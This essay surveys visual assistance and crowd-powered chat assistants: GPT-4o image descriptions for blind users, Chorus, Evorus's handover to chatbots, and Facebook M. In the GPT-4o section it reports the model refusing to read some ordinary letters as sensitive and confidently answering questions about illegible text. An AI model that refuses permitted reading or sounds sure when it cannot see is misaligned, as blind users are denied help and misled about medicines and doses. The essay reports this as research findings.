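Measuring an error rate requires someone who can see the pictures to compare them with the answers. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. For two weeks in late 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people used an application built on GPT-4o and made 551 diary entries. The researchers found nothing invented in 91.8 per cent of the opening descriptions. In an earlier diary study, which used a captioning program from before language models, the group gave full marks to only 32 per cent of the captions, though on a somewhat different scale.

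The model did less well on the follow-up questions. The researchers judged that the photographs contained the answers to 549 of them. The model answered 56.6 per cent of these correctly and another 6.4 per cent correctly but incompletely. It gave wholly or partly false answers to 22.2 per cent and declined to answer most of the rest.

These figures cannot be compared directly with the 71 correct first answers out of 82 from VizWiz. The VizWiz count included answers explaining that a picture was unusable, while the GPT-4o count excluded questions that the picture could not answer. The follow-up questions were probably also harder, since people tend to ask about what the description left out.

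Reading text was the most common request and went wrong most often. Of 156 such questions, the model answered 54 with false information, such as a wrong cooking time or a dose of 200 milligrams instead of 100. It declined to answer another 28, mostly because it classed the text as sensitive. It refused to read some letters but read one participant's salary details aloud in full. When the text was illegible, it tended to answer anyway and to sound confident.

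Poor photographs still cause many of the errors. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 1,859 pictures of household products from the VizWiz dataset. The best model identified 98 per cent of products in clear pictures, but 75 per cent when the picture was blurred, badly framed, rotated or otherwise flawed. GPT-4.1 identified 69 per cent when a picture had several of these flaws. Cans were harder to identify than flat packages because the label curves away from the camera. A sighted person can recognise Campbell's corn chowder in one of the blurred pictures, but none of the four models named it fully and accurately.

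Newer models have since outperformed all of these, so error rates may now be lower, but general test scores are a poor guide to how much lower. ScienceNews.dk's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* reports that Anders Søgaard and colleagues examined the usual tests of AI vision and kept finding clear, well-composed pictures taken by sighted people. Gurari and colleagues had found the same mismatch with blind people's photographs in 2018.

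On the evidence so far, the social-technical gap has narrowed a great deal for this task. In 2010, only a person could answer a freely worded question about a photograph. A phone can now do it within seconds, and its answer is nearly always right for a clear picture of a product. People are still better with poor pictures and in some situations where the helper needs to take the initiative.

For *(Computer) Vision in Action*, Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026) filmed a blind woman in Denmark as she looked for a stain on a blanket, first with an AI voice agent that could see through her phone's camera and a few moments later with an experienced human helper over the phone. The helper could speak up about something that came into view without waiting for a question, and the researchers found that the search depended on this ability. The agent did not start speaking in response to anything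 it saw. A test with still photographs would miss this ability, though two recordings of one person cannot show how common the difficulty is.

Other products already describe a scene continuously. *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026) reports on ScribeMe, an app for phones and smart glasses that has thousands of users in 140 countries. On a safari in Kenya, it gave a blind 16-year-old a running commentary on the animals, how far away they were and what they were doing. Choosing what to mention on safari is easier than noticing the one thing a person is looking for, so this example does not show whether such a tool would have helped Laura.

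### When users still call a person

Many blind people use both AI and human help. In March 2025, Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who regularly used AI to describe images. About 77 per cent used it to identify products at least weekly, and half used a remote sighted helper for the same purpose just as often. Roughly two thirds said they would usually choose AI to read a food label or identify an unknown item at home. Because the survey included only AI users, it probably understates how much blind people in general depend on human help.

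Privacy can be a reason to prefer AI to a human helper, who sees whatever the camera sees. More than half of those surveyed said they would use only AI when privacy mattered most. But the preference depends on where the picture goes. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, asked people with and without disabilities whether they would rather have AI or a human read sensitive information to them. Sixty per cent preferred AI if the tool neither kept nor shared the picture, but only 17 per cent of the disabled users did if it shared the picture with a technology company.

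Human help has also become more specialised. In August 2026, Be My Eyes (2026) announced that customers of the phone company Tracfone could reach trained specialists by live video at any hour. These specialists can know the company's products, which a volunteer or a worker paid by the question probably would not.

People also ask a human to check what the AI has told them. Hanuschock and Silverman's survey included 290 blind and low-vision people who used AI descriptions, 76 per cent of them for details such as what is in a can. Of the 290, 21 per cent said that a mistake by the AI had hurt them. One used AI to help with tax forms, then checked with a person and found that it would have caused serious errors. Another asked for the directions on a tube of medicated cream and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. That user now always confirms such instructions with a human.

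These users' reports give the reality check argument some support, because they describe real errors that a person caught or could have caught. The survey did not measure how often human readers made mistakes, though the three oven temperatures show that they sometimes do. No one counted the cases in which a user called a person and learned only that the AI had been right.

The user decides when to call a person, but has little information for judging whether an answer is wrong. They may notice an absurd instruction, such as to chew a skin cream, but a wrong dose of 200 milligrams can sound plausible. Garg and colleagues cite an experiment in which blind participants noticed only about half of an object recogniser's mistakes with common foods, even after repeated attempts. Someone who asks for a second opinion only when an answer sounds odd will therefore miss many errors. Having a person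 read every medicine label takes more of other people's time, but it works even when the wrong answer sounds right.

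## Chorus: a group of workers holds one conversation

VizWiz left users to choose between conflicting answers and gave them no way to talk to the people helping them. Chorus, a chat assistant, addressed both problems. Its workers agreed on each reply before the user saw it, and the user could keep asking questions.

Lasecki, Wesley and colleagues presented Chorus in 2013, when assistants such as Apple's Siri could handle only a limited set of requests. One hired person could have held a freer conversation, but a Mechanical Turk worker might get distracted, misunderstand the task or leave after a few minutes. Chorus therefore gave each conversation to a group whose members could come and go, and made the group look like a single assistant.

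### Proposing and voting

Say a user asks for things to do in Houston that are not too touristy. Each worker sees the question and the other workers' proposed replies on a web page, and can write a reply or vote for someone else's. The user sees a reply only after it gets enough votes. In one laboratory conversation about Houston, a confused worker kept recommending Boston. The others did not vote for those messages, so the user never saw them.

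The laboratory version sent a reply once a majority of the connected workers supported it. Workers who disconnected lost their votes. Otherwise someone could have backed a poor reply and then left, shrinking the group and lowering the number of votes needed. For the public version, launched in 2016, Huang and colleagues set the threshold at 40 per cent of the workers present. A lower threshold gets replies out sooner but lets more weak ones through.

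*A Crowd-Powered Conversational Assistant That Automates Itself Over Time* (Huang, 2018) describes a later rule that also counted votes against a reply. Each vote against cancelled half a vote in favour, and the resulting total had to exceed 40 per cent of the number of workers for the reply to pass. With five workers present, a reply with three votes in favour would pass with one vote against it but not with two.

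In that version, when the group accepted one proposal, all the others disappeared, since they might no longer fit the conversation. This was hard on workers who had spent time looking something up, so the page let workers resend any of their last five proposals.

New workers had to catch up quickly, so the page showed them earlier conversations with the same user. It also had a board next to the chat where workers noted important facts, such as which city the user was in. In the first prototype, the workers who were chatting also voted on which facts mattered most. Lasecki and colleagues found that doing both at once was too much, so they gave the board to a separate group. In the public version, the chatting workers ran the board again, but they no longer ranked the facts, and the newest appeared at the top.

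### Points for agreeing and for waiting

Workers earned points that were converted into pay, with 1,000 points worth one cent in the laboratory design. Any action on the page earned 20 points, voting for a reply that the group later accepted earned 1,000, and writing such a reply earned 3,000. Workers could therefore earn more than a trivial amount only by writing replies that others would support, or by recognising them. A flat rate for every message would have encouraged them to send many careless ones. Each further contribution before the user's next message earned less than the one before, up to a limit of three.

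The scheme does not reward anyone for checking facts. Lasecki and colleagues imagined a user with a food allergy. One worker proposes a restaurant whose name gives no hint that it serves seafood, and the others approve it without looking at the menu. Workers can easily catch obvious mistakes by voting, such as a suggestion about the wrong city, but voting is a much weaker check on mistakes that take research to discover.

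The public version also gave workers points for adding facts to the board and for waiting. A user might take several minutes to write back, and workers paid only for their replies would have had little reason to stay.

### Four scripted tasks

Lasecki and colleagues tested Chorus with 12 users and 100 workers, most of them from Mechanical Turk. The users followed loose scripts for four tasks: finding things to do in Houston, choosing a dog for a small flat in Washington, planning an unusual dinner date, and getting a lasagne recipe that met dietary restrictions they mentioned only later. Each user did one task with the full version of Chorus, one with a group that did not vote, one with a single worker and one with Google.

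Groups, with or without voting, gave users the information they wanted in all 24 tests. The single worker failed in 4 of 12, twice by not responding and twice by exceeding the 30-minute limit. Groups also responded faster, averaging 44.6 seconds per question without voting and 50.1 seconds with it, compared with 103.4 seconds for a single worker.

In return, users saw fewer irrelevant messages. Four of the researchers read all 960 messages and judged 88.3 per cent to be on topic. The workers accepted only 68.6 per cent of messages, and 95.6 per cent of those were on topic. If these percentages all refer to the same 960, voting held back about 300 messages, of which roughly 80 were off topic and 220 were on topic. Losing those 220 probably did little harm because another reply usually took their place, whereas someone who reviews a single answer from a machine has no other answer to use if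 they reject it.

The group fully answered 92.85 per cent of the users' questions, partly answered 3.38 per cent and failed to answer 3.77 per cent. A full answer had to give the user something to act on. The researchers did not report checking whether prices, recipes and opening times were right, so the figure shows that workers paid attention to what users asked, but is weaker evidence that their answers were accurate.

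Users were quicker with Google, spending no more than 5 minutes on a search, while conversations with Chorus averaged 11 minutes and 21 seconds. Most users still volunteered that they preferred Chorus, because the answers were easier to scan and included things they would not have thought to search for. One user was adding up the prices of several attractions in Houston when a worker mentioned a city pass that covered many of them.

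A separate experiment tested the board. The researchers invented an earlier conversation about a trip and put the important facts on the board themselves, including the city and what the user could not eat. New workers then took over, and a live user talked to them as if they already knew these facts. In 8 of 10 conversations, the workers used the facts without a reminder. In the other two, they needed a hint but then quickly found what they had missed.

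This test shows that strangers can pick up a conversation from good notes. The researchers wrote those notes themselves, so it doesn't show whether workers would have written good ones. The researchers also didn't run the same test without the board, so nobody knows how much it added to reading the old messages.

### The first month in public

Chorus opened to the public on 20 May 2016 as a contact in Google Hangouts, a messaging service. Huang and colleagues advertised it on student mailing lists at several universities and on social media. The people who signed up were unpaid, and the researchers told them to use Chorus for "anything, anytime, anywhere".

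In the first month, 59 people held 320 conversations with Chorus. The average conversation lasted 10.63 minutes and contained 25.87 messages, about 8 from the user and 18 from the workers. When people asked what Chorus was for, the researchers said they did not really know. One user asked which suitcases she could take on a flight. Others asked for gift ideas for a daughter, had a paragraph proofread or talked about problems in a relationship. One tried to learn Spanish from a worker who happened to be a native speaker.

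This freedom exposed four problems that the laboratory study had not. In the laboratory, but not in public, sessions stopped once the user had an answer, each group began with at least four or five workers, and users had a script to follow.

### Knowing when a conversation is over

Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so somebody had to decide when a task was finished. Huang and colleagues let the workers decide. Once two workers had earned enough points and declared the conversation over, Chorus closed it for everyone.

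Workers kept asking users whether they were done, and each worker had a different idea of when to ask. A user who wanted to know what to eat after dental surgery was asked "Is there anything else I can help you with?", brought up cold pumpkin congee, and then got the same question again. The user wrote, "Why keep asking?" Users themselves did not always know whether they had finished. One thanked the workers for suggesting a musical and seemed ready to leave, but a worker then asked about food.

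Many users stopped replying. Chorus closed a conversation after 15 minutes of silence, or after 45 if the two sides had barely begun to talk. One user, who had asked about renting wedding gowns in Seattle, came back after 40 minutes to write "Thanks". Chorus treated the message as a new conversation and started recruiting workers again. Workers complained about long waits even though they were earning points, and one asked a user "Are you there?" after two minutes.

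### Bad workers and an abusive user

Voting filtered out most bad replies, but it requires several workers. To keep the wait short, Chorus let the first one or two workers reply without approval, and a few abused this. A user who asked how to back up a database received a link to a comedy clip from a talk show. In another conversation, a worker mocked a user's fear of never finding a job after finishing a thesis. Huang and colleagues found only these two cases of open hostility, even counting their own tests before the launch.

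Other misconduct was less obvious. One worker pressed a user for their real name and claimed that Chorus had to verify it. Some workers voted for almost everything, which flooded users with messages. The fact board had no voting, and one worker filled it with 50 "a"s and 30 "d"s.

The researchers had not expected users to be a threat to the workers. One user sent sexual messages, hate speech and threats to commit crimes over nearly three conversations. Some workers offered comfort or tried to talk the user out of breaking the law, and one left. Huang and colleagues concluded from the messages that the user had thought Chorus was a machine. The user wrote "sorry to disturb you" on realising that people were answering, and behaved normally from then on. The researchers blocked the account after workers reported it.

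The abuse of Chorus's workers adds to the ethical case against hiding a person, because people may treat a worker worse when they don't know a person is there. This risk grows as the group passes more convincingly for one machine.

### Finding workers at any hour

A conversation could start at any time, and unlike VizWiz, Chorus had no photograph to give it a head start on recruiting workers. It began recruiting when the first message arrived and automatically replied that it would be able to chat in a few minutes.

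A standby pool would have been the quickest solution. Huang and colleagues paid 20 cents for half an hour of waiting. At that rate, keeping ten workers waiting around the clock would have cost $115.20 a day including Amazon's fee, or about $3,500 a month. With ten conversations a day, the pool would have added more than $11 to the price of each.

Instead, Chorus advertised ten places on Mechanical Turk whenever a conversation began. If the conversation ended before workers had taken all ten, later arrivals could use the remaining places to wait up to 30 minutes for the next user. This cost $5.05 per conversation, including Amazon's 40 per cent fee. Huang and colleagues give a daily cost of $28.90, but the bonuses workers earned through points, which that figure excludes, brought the total to about $52. Each worker received 36 cents on average, or about $2 an hour for a conversation of average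 length. That is far below the American minimum wage, which Lasecki and colleagues had expected workers to exceed.

Users also waited much longer than in the laboratory. The preprint of the 2016 study and Huang's dissertation both give an average of 72.01 seconds between the user's first message and the workers' first reply. Huang and colleagues' paper on the smart speaker cites the 2016 study but gives an average turnaround time of 88.35 seconds. Workers replied within 30 seconds in a quarter of conversations and within two minutes in 88 per cent, but several conversations took more than five minutes to get a reply. The researchers later adjusted the points and recruited fewer people at a time, which cut the cost to $2.29 per conversation and raised the average wait to 110.43 seconds.

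*A 10-Month-Long Deployment Study of On-Demand Recruiting for Low-Latency Crowdsourcing* (Huang and Bigham, 2017) covers 745 conversations that used the improved recruiting method. Chorus now tried to recruit eight workers for each conversation. It called back any workers already waiting and advertised for the rest. Waiting workers earned two points a second, and in most months more than 80 per cent of them responded within the required 20 seconds. But half the time nobody was waiting when a conversation began. Of the 6,823 places that workers took, 46 per cent ended without a conversation to join.

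In a survey of 101 of these workers, Huang found that they minded the low pay for waiting more than the waiting itself. About four in five usually did other tasks in the meantime. A standby pool was cheap per person partly because workers could earn money elsewhere while they waited. That advantage would disappear if the job needed their full attention.

### Questions that voting cannot settle

Voting works when most people can recognise the better answer. But users soon asked questions to which each worker had a different answer, and none was better than the others. A user in Pittsburgh asked Chorus where it was and was told the United Kingdom. Another user asked the same question and was told Florida. Presumably the workers who answered were giving their own locations.

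Workers also gave conflicting opinions within a single conversation. When a user asked whether the Bible was God's word, one worker wrote that God did not exist, and another wrote that they believed in God but not in everything in the Bible. Sometimes the workers stopped pretending to be one person. When a user asked why Chorus's English was so bad, a worker explained that English was a second language. The user asked what the first language was, and learned that worker 43 spoke Malayalam and that several people were present.

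Users also asked Chorus to do things, such as reserve a table at a restaurant. A group can vote on what to say about a restaurant, but one particular person has to phone the restaurant to book a table. Workers often agreed to such requests, but users rarely supplied the details, and Huang and colleagues suspected that the users were only testing what Chorus could do.

Lasecki and colleagues had foreseen part of this in 2013. They suggested giving the assistant a fixed character, with software to vote down replies that contradicted it. The character could have included facts such as Chorus's home town, but it would have been harder to write down in advance what Chorus thought about every subject a user might raise.

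### What open conversation revealed

Chorus gave users something that software could not. In 2016, commercial assistants mostly handled requests for things like the weather and directions. Two years later, Huang notes, no team had met Amazon's million-dollar challenge to build a program that could keep up a good social conversation for 20 minutes. The social-technical gap argument was right about Chorus at the time, but language models have since removed that reason for hiring a group.

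The records of what people asked have stayed useful longer. Looking back in 2020, Huang reported that users left out important context until the assistant asked for it, and that using Chorus could be slower than doing a familiar task oneself. Designers of an automatic assistant could use both findings. They also have to decide what it should say when users ask where it lives or whether it believes in God. They would not have learned of those questions from a prototype that understood only commands about the weather.

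Other discoveries were about the workforce. Keeping an automatic assistant waiting costs nothing, so it does not need to know when a conversation is over. It also does not need to recruit workers within a minute, or use votes to stop one of them from insulting the user. Much of what Huang and colleagues learned from the public deployment was how to run a human-powered component, which is useful to anyone building another one but reveals little about what users need.

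The evidence on demand is weak. The users, many of them probably students, had volunteered to try something new and did not pay the $5 that each conversation cost. Replies took a minute or more, so anyone in a hurry would have gone elsewhere, and the records probably contain too few urgent requests. Use also fell from about ten conversations a day in the first month to fewer than three a day between July 2016 and April 2017. Some early users may just have been curious, and the researchers may also have advertised less. Lasecki and colleagues had scored the replies in the laboratory, but the report on the first public month contains no comparable measure of reply quality.

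In two years, more than 420 people held over 2,200 conversations with Chorus. The workers' votes recorded which replies they preferred at each point, and Evorus later used such votes to automate part of the work.

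## Evorus: passing Chorus's work from people to software

Chorus hired workers to propose replies and vote on them, and a conversation still cost more than $2 after its designers had cut back on recruiting. The usual way to replace the workers would have been to keep paying them and save the conversations as training data for a program. The program would be of no use until it could hold conversations without them.

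In *Evorus*, Huang, Chang and Bigham (2018) tried a gradual handover instead. Programs proposed replies and voted in the same chat as the workers. Workers could ignore bad suggestions, so even a program that was right a third of the time could contribute. The workers' choices also became training data, so the programs would take over more of the work over time.

Kelley had managed something similar with his calendar program in 15 sessions, but it handled only appointments, while people asked Chorus about anything. A university announcement, Spice's *Crowd Workers, AI Make Conversational Agents Smarter* (2018), describes the hope that software would answer a growing share of questions while the number of workers needed for the "long tail" stayed about the same. To support that hope, a trial has to show that conversations stay as good as before and that workers do a shrinking share of the work.

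### Choosing a chatbot

Developers could connect any program that took in the conversation so far and returned a reply. For each user message, Evorus gave every connected chatbot a score:

score = P(bot) × similarity(message, bot)

P(bot) is the chatbot's overall record, roughly the share of user messages for which workers accepted its reply. A new chatbot has no record, so Evorus gave it an imaginary one of 24.9 acceptances and 58.1 failures:

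P(bot) = (accepted replies + 24.9) / (user messages since the bot joined + 24.9 + 58.1)

A new chatbot therefore starts at 24.9 / 83, or 0.30. If workers accept 10 of its replies over the next 100 user messages, its value falls to 34.9 / 183, or about 0.19. Its actual acceptance rate is 0.10, but the imaginary messages keep a few early votes from having too much influence. Huang and colleagues chose 0.30 because four chatbots in a pilot had averaged 0.41 when a reply needed one vote, and they planned to require two.

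The similarity term measures how well the message fits the chatbot's subject. Evorus represented each word by 200 numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways, and represented a message by the average of its words' numbers. It then compared the message's distance from the average of all users' messages with its distance from the average of the messages this chatbot had answered successfully.

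similarity = distance from all messages / (distance from the bot's messages + distance from all messages)

The result is 1 if the message falls exactly on the chatbot's subject and 0.5 if it is equally far from both points. A developer could supply examples, such as "Find me a sushi restaurant in Seattle!", to give a new chatbot a subject before it had answered anything. Evorus called the chatbot with the highest score and another one at random, so low-ranked chatbots could still improve their records.

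The formula puts specialist chatbots at a disadvantage, because P(bot) counts every user message, including those outside the chatbot's subject. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages are about tides, and a tide chatbot answers all 10 correctly. Its record is 34.9 / 1,083, or 0.03, so its score cannot exceed 0.03, even with a perfect similarity of 1. A general chatbot with 100 accepted replies has a record of 0.12, so a similarity of 0.5 gives it a score of 0.06. Evorus would call the general chatbot first for a question about tides, and would call the tide chatbot only if the random pick selected it. This is a serious drawback for a system meant to cover rare requests by adding many small programs.

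Some abilities aren't tied to one topic. Huang later gave the example of negotiation, which comes up in conversations about salaries, houses and shopping, so a score based on topic would rarely pick out a chatbot that was good at it. The same applies to social conversation.

### Old answers and automatic votes

Evorus could also repeat what workers had told earlier users. Huang and colleagues searched ten months of Chorus conversations for replies that workers had accepted with no votes against them, and found 3,814 user messages with at least one such reply. When a new message arrived, Evorus found the two replies whose original messages were most similar to it and suggested one of them at random.

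The stock of answers grows with every conversation, without any retraining. But an old answer may not fit a new question, even if the wording is similar. Two people can ask about tonight's weather in the same words and need different answers, so workers saw the old reply only as a suggestion.

Automating the votes was riskier, because a vote can send a reply to the user. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell good replies from bad, using 1,682 replies that workers had approved and 674 that they had voted down. Of the replies it labelled good, 74 per cent were good, which is hardly better than the 71 per cent it would have got by approving everything. It recognised only 13 per cent of the bad replies, so the researchers let it vote for replies but never against them. Its votes also depended partly on who had written the reply, because its three most useful clues concerned that worker's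 past record.

The classifier gave each judgement a confidence score, and the researchers had to decide how high the score should be for the classifier to vote. They calculated how many of the workers' reward points an automatic vote would save. A correct vote saves 600 points, because Evorus doesn't have to pay a worker 100 for voting and 500 for agreeing with the group.

A mistaken vote costs points only if it gives a bad reply enough support to go out. In a test on other Chorus messages, this would have happened 69.2 per cent of the time. The author of the bad reply then earns 1,000 points, and each worker who voted for it earns 500. Such replies had votes from 0.569 workers on average, so a mistaken vote costs

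0.692 × (500 × 0.569 + 1,000) ≈ 889 points.

The expected saving for each message is then

TPR × 600 − FPR × 889,

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of good replies that get an automatic vote, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of bad replies that get one.

The researchers estimated that a confidence threshold of 0.65 would save the most points, but they chose 0.7 to be more careful. At 0.7, the classifier voted for 74.5 per cent of the good replies, and 82.3 per cent of its votes went to good ones. These figures imply that it also voted for about 40 per cent of the bad replies and saved about 90 points per message. If it had voted for every reply it labelled good, it would have voted for about 87 per cent of the bad ones and, according to the formula, lost about 180 points.

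However, the formula assumes that good and bad replies are equally common, although good ones outnumbered bad ones by five to two in the training data. At that ratio, the saving is roughly 220 points with the threshold and 200 without it. The threshold therefore matters more for protecting users than for saving points, since the classifier would approve twice as many bad replies without it. The formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only the pay wasted on a bad reply, not the reply's effect on the user.

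In practice, people kept control of which replies were sent. The automatic voter, which the researchers called the vote bot, voted only on replies that workers had written, and a chatbot's reply always needed a worker's vote.

### The 2017 trial

Eighty people held 281 conversations with Evorus between March and September 2017. In Phase 1, Evorus used the vote bot and called one of four general chatbots at random every half minute. One repeated old Chorus answers, and another searched transcripts of television interviews. The third, Cleverbot, was an existing program that drew on more than 200 million of its own conversations. The fourth, Filler Bot, chose at random from 13 stock phrases.

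From May to late August, the researchers switched off all automation and had workers run the conversations. In Phase 2, which ran for about two weeks in September, they added chatbot scoring and two specialist chatbots, one for weather and one for restaurants. Evorus now called two chatbots every ten seconds, and each of their replies needed two votes.

| | Phase 1 | Workers only | Phase 2 (automated conversations) |
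|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' messages per conversation | 13.58 | 12.98 | 15.74 |
| Chatbot messages per conversation | 1.93 | 0 | 2.40 |
| Chatbots' share of replies | 12.44% | 0 | 13.25% |
| Workers' votes per accepted reply | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.90 |

The 2018 paper misprints the average number of chatbot messages per conversation in Phase 1 as 13.58, next to 13.6 for workers. Those figures would mean that chatbots sent half of Evorus's replies, but the same paragraph puts their share at 12.44 per cent. That share implies about 1.9 chatbot messages per conversation, and Huang's 2020 paper gives 1.93 for chatbots and 13.58 for workers.

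Workers cast 13.81 per cent fewer votes per accepted reply in Phase 1 than when they worked alone. The vote bot can account for only part of this drop, because it added 0.11 votes per reply while the workers' votes fell by 0.17. Some of the rest may come from the chatbots' replies, which needed only one vote.

The cost of each reply fell by about a third, from $0.211 with workers alone to $0.142 in Phase 1. But Phase 1 conversations also had more replies over which to spread the cost of recruiting workers. Multiplying the cost per reply by the number of replies gives about $2.74 per conversation with workers alone and $2.20 in Phase 1, a reduction of 20 per cent.

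Workers wrote slightly more messages per conversation with the chatbots than without them, but users also wrote more in Phase 1. If workers had answered at the same rate as when they worked alone, they would have written about 14.7 messages per conversation, 1.1 more than they did. By that estimate, somewhat more than half of the chatbots' 1.93 replies per conversation replaced workers' messages, and the rest were extra.

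Even these differences may have other causes, because the phases ran one after another with largely different users. Phase 1 had 34 users, the period without automation had 42 and Phase 2 had 26. These add up to 102, so some of the 80 people took part in more than one period. Huang and colleagues recruited partly through university mailing lists, and the period without automation covered the summer, when students may ask about different things.

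### Whether the conversations stayed as good

Huang and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers rate the quality of 54 conversations with automated replies and 46 without, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those with automated replies scored slightly higher for satisfaction (3.57 against 3.47) and comfort (3.66 against 3.56), but lower for clarity (3.74 against 4.04) and responsiveness (3.52 against 3.88). The researchers concluded that automation had not made conversations worse, but the two declines are about three times as large as the two gains. The raters were reading other people's conversations and did not need the answers themselves.

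Phase 2 had a better design because Evorus used automation in a random half of the conversations and asked the users themselves to rate their conversations. Users gave the automated conversations an average rating of 4.50 and the others 4.00. Only 13 people answered, four of them after automated conversations, so the difference is very weak evidence.

In Phase 1, workers accepted 41.67 per cent of Filler Bot's phrases, the highest rate of the four chatbots. They accepted about 31 per cent of the old Chorus answers and 72.04 per cent of what other workers wrote. When a user asked where some wildfires were, Filler Bot happened to reply, "Can you provide some more details?" Another of its phrases, "Is there anything else I can help you with?", had annoyed Chorus users when workers kept asking it.

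A phrase that fits almost anywhere is easy to accept, even if it gives the user no information. This is a problem for a system that learns from acceptance, because it will call the chatbot with the safest phrases more often. When Huang and colleagues required two votes in Phase 2, the old Chorus answers overtook the stock phrases, so the stricter rule reduced the problem.

The two specialist chatbots were useful when Evorus called them. In one conversation about the weather in Afghanistan, a worker asked which city, the user answered Kabul, and the weather chatbot supplied the forecast. But Evorus ranked the weather chatbot first for only 47 per cent of weather messages, and the restaurant chatbot first for 20 per cent of restaurant messages. Huang and colleagues expected these figures to rise as the chatbots collected more successful examples.

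The trial does not show the steady progress that the handover required. A 2017 paper by Huang, Chang and colleagues, also called *Evorus*, had put the share of automated replies at 12.84 per cent after about three weeks. In the trial, the share was 12.44 per cent for the whole of Phase 1 and 13.25 per cent in Phase 2, when Evorus called chatbots six times as often. Workers also cast more votes per accepted reply in Phase 2 than they had without automation, because each chatbot reply needed two votes. Two weeks is a short time for a system to learn, and the researchers described Phase 2 as an experiment with settings, so a longer trial might have gone better. The evidence shows that workers can keep a service usable while weak programs take part, but it does not show that the programs go on to replace the workers.

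### Facebook M

Facebook tried the same handover with a far larger budget. In August 2015 it introduced M, an assistant in its Messenger app that people could ask to reserve a table, order flowers or argue with their cable company. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*, software drafted a reply to each request, and a contractor either sent it or wrote a better one. Either choice gave the software feedback on its draft.

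The contractors' other work was training data too. Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs* quotes Alex Lebrun, whose language-processing company Facebook had bought, as saying "we record every step". David Marcus, the head of Messenger, said in November 2015 that he thought M had a good chance of reaching a wide audience.

Facebook's researchers first estimated that M would need tens of thousands of queries before it could book a restaurant without human help. The Information's *Behind Facebook's Messenger Missteps*, citing a person with knowledge of the planning, reported that the estimate later grew to many millions. Quartz's *Facebook is shuttering M, its personal assistant* reported that only about 2,000 people in California ever had access to M. Each of them would have had to make a thousand restaurant queries for the group to supply even two million.

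M needed many more users to collect enough data, but every new user meant more work for the contractors. Evorus had the same problem on a smaller scale, since its 3,814 old messages had to cover every subject people might bring up.

Facebook closed M on 19 January 2018, after contractors had answered requests around the clock for more than two years. It said it had wanted to find out what people needed from an assistant and had "learned a lot". The company did not blame the software, so the estimate in The Information is only indirect evidence of why it closed M.

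M's automatic suggestions remained in Messenger, offering stickers, polls and short prewritten replies when certain subjects came up in a conversation. CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018) reports that when a reporter and a friend were discussing a novel about corpses drained of blood, M suggested that they make dinner plans. Facebook had kept some simple tasks that software could attempt and dropped the difficult ones, along with the people who did them. The Evorus researchers hoped for the reverse, with workers staying on to handle unusual questions.

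### How software took over open conversation

General language models avoided the shortage of data because people had already written most of the training text for other reasons. A model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of books, websites and other writing. Developers then pay people to write good example answers and to compare the model's answers. Further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer the raters preferred.

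Evorus needed a suitable chatbot or an old answer for each kind of request. A language model composes a new answer and can apply what it learned from text on one subject to a question about another. Evorus's results suggest that more conversations alone would not have been enough. Cleverbot reused replies from more than 200 million conversations, yet workers accepted only 31 per cent of its suggestions.

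Facebook's next attempt at open conversation relied on a model trained beforehand. Fortune's *Facebook creates the most human chatbot yet* (2020) reports that the company trained a chatbot on separate conversational skills, then on a new dataset that combined them. The chatbot could follow a user from joking to a serious subject, or respond to a goldfish's death with sympathy instead of a fact.

People still do a lot of work for these systems, mostly before the user asks anything. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that among 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 58 had used them to evaluate model output and 38 to train models. Workers had also begun to test chatbots by talking to them. Scientific American described a Facebook research platform that connected experimental programs with people on Mechanical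 Turk for this purpose.

Moving work from people to software did not necessarily improve pay. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a report by Perrigo that OpenAI used Kenyan workers, paid less than $2 an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic. Chorus's workers had earned about the same.

The economics are different, however, because one round of training serves every later user. If a company spends $10 million on ratings and the model then holds a billion conversations, the ratings add one cent to the cost of each. Running the model also costs money, but the company doesn't have to recruit workers for every conversation or make users wait for them. People supply training data and ratings, but the system no longer has a human-powered component.

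Workers' approval was also the main training signal in Evorus. Huang and colleagues were right that such judgements could teach software which replies people prefer. But open conversation became automatic mainly through models trained elsewhere on far more text, not through gradually replacing workers inside a running service.

### Workers who ask a language model

Language models also affect the people a system hires for being human, because a worker paid by the task can paste the question into a chatbot and send back its answer. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise scientific abstracts. From recorded keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46 per cent had used a language model.

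Later estimates range from 1 per cent to over 80 per cent, partly because they measure different things. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) describe a five-minute survey about drones that they ran in the summer of 2025 with 50 people on Prolific, a platform for academic studies, and 49 on Mechanical Turk. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once for every open question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8 per cent of the Prolific group and 83.7 per cent of the Mechanical Turk group.

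Xu and Malkin could not confirm that everyone they flagged had used a model. About 41 per cent of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. The result may reflect the decline of Mechanical Turk as much as the behaviour of crowd workers in general.

The latest and largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their records of 712,930 completed studies. Workers had used ChatGPT for only 1 per cent of these submissions, and the rate had not risen detectably in more than three years. Yet 68.4 per cent of the workers had used it for a study at least once. The top 5 per cent of workers made 64.1 per cent of the assisted submissions.

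These workers all used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably makes the estimate too high for Prolific as a whole. But about three quarters also used other AI services more than once a month, and the researchers could not see those conversations. Workers' own accounts also suggest that the practice is uncommon on Prolific. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6 per cent of participants in a survey of German residents said they used AI to write responses or choose answers.

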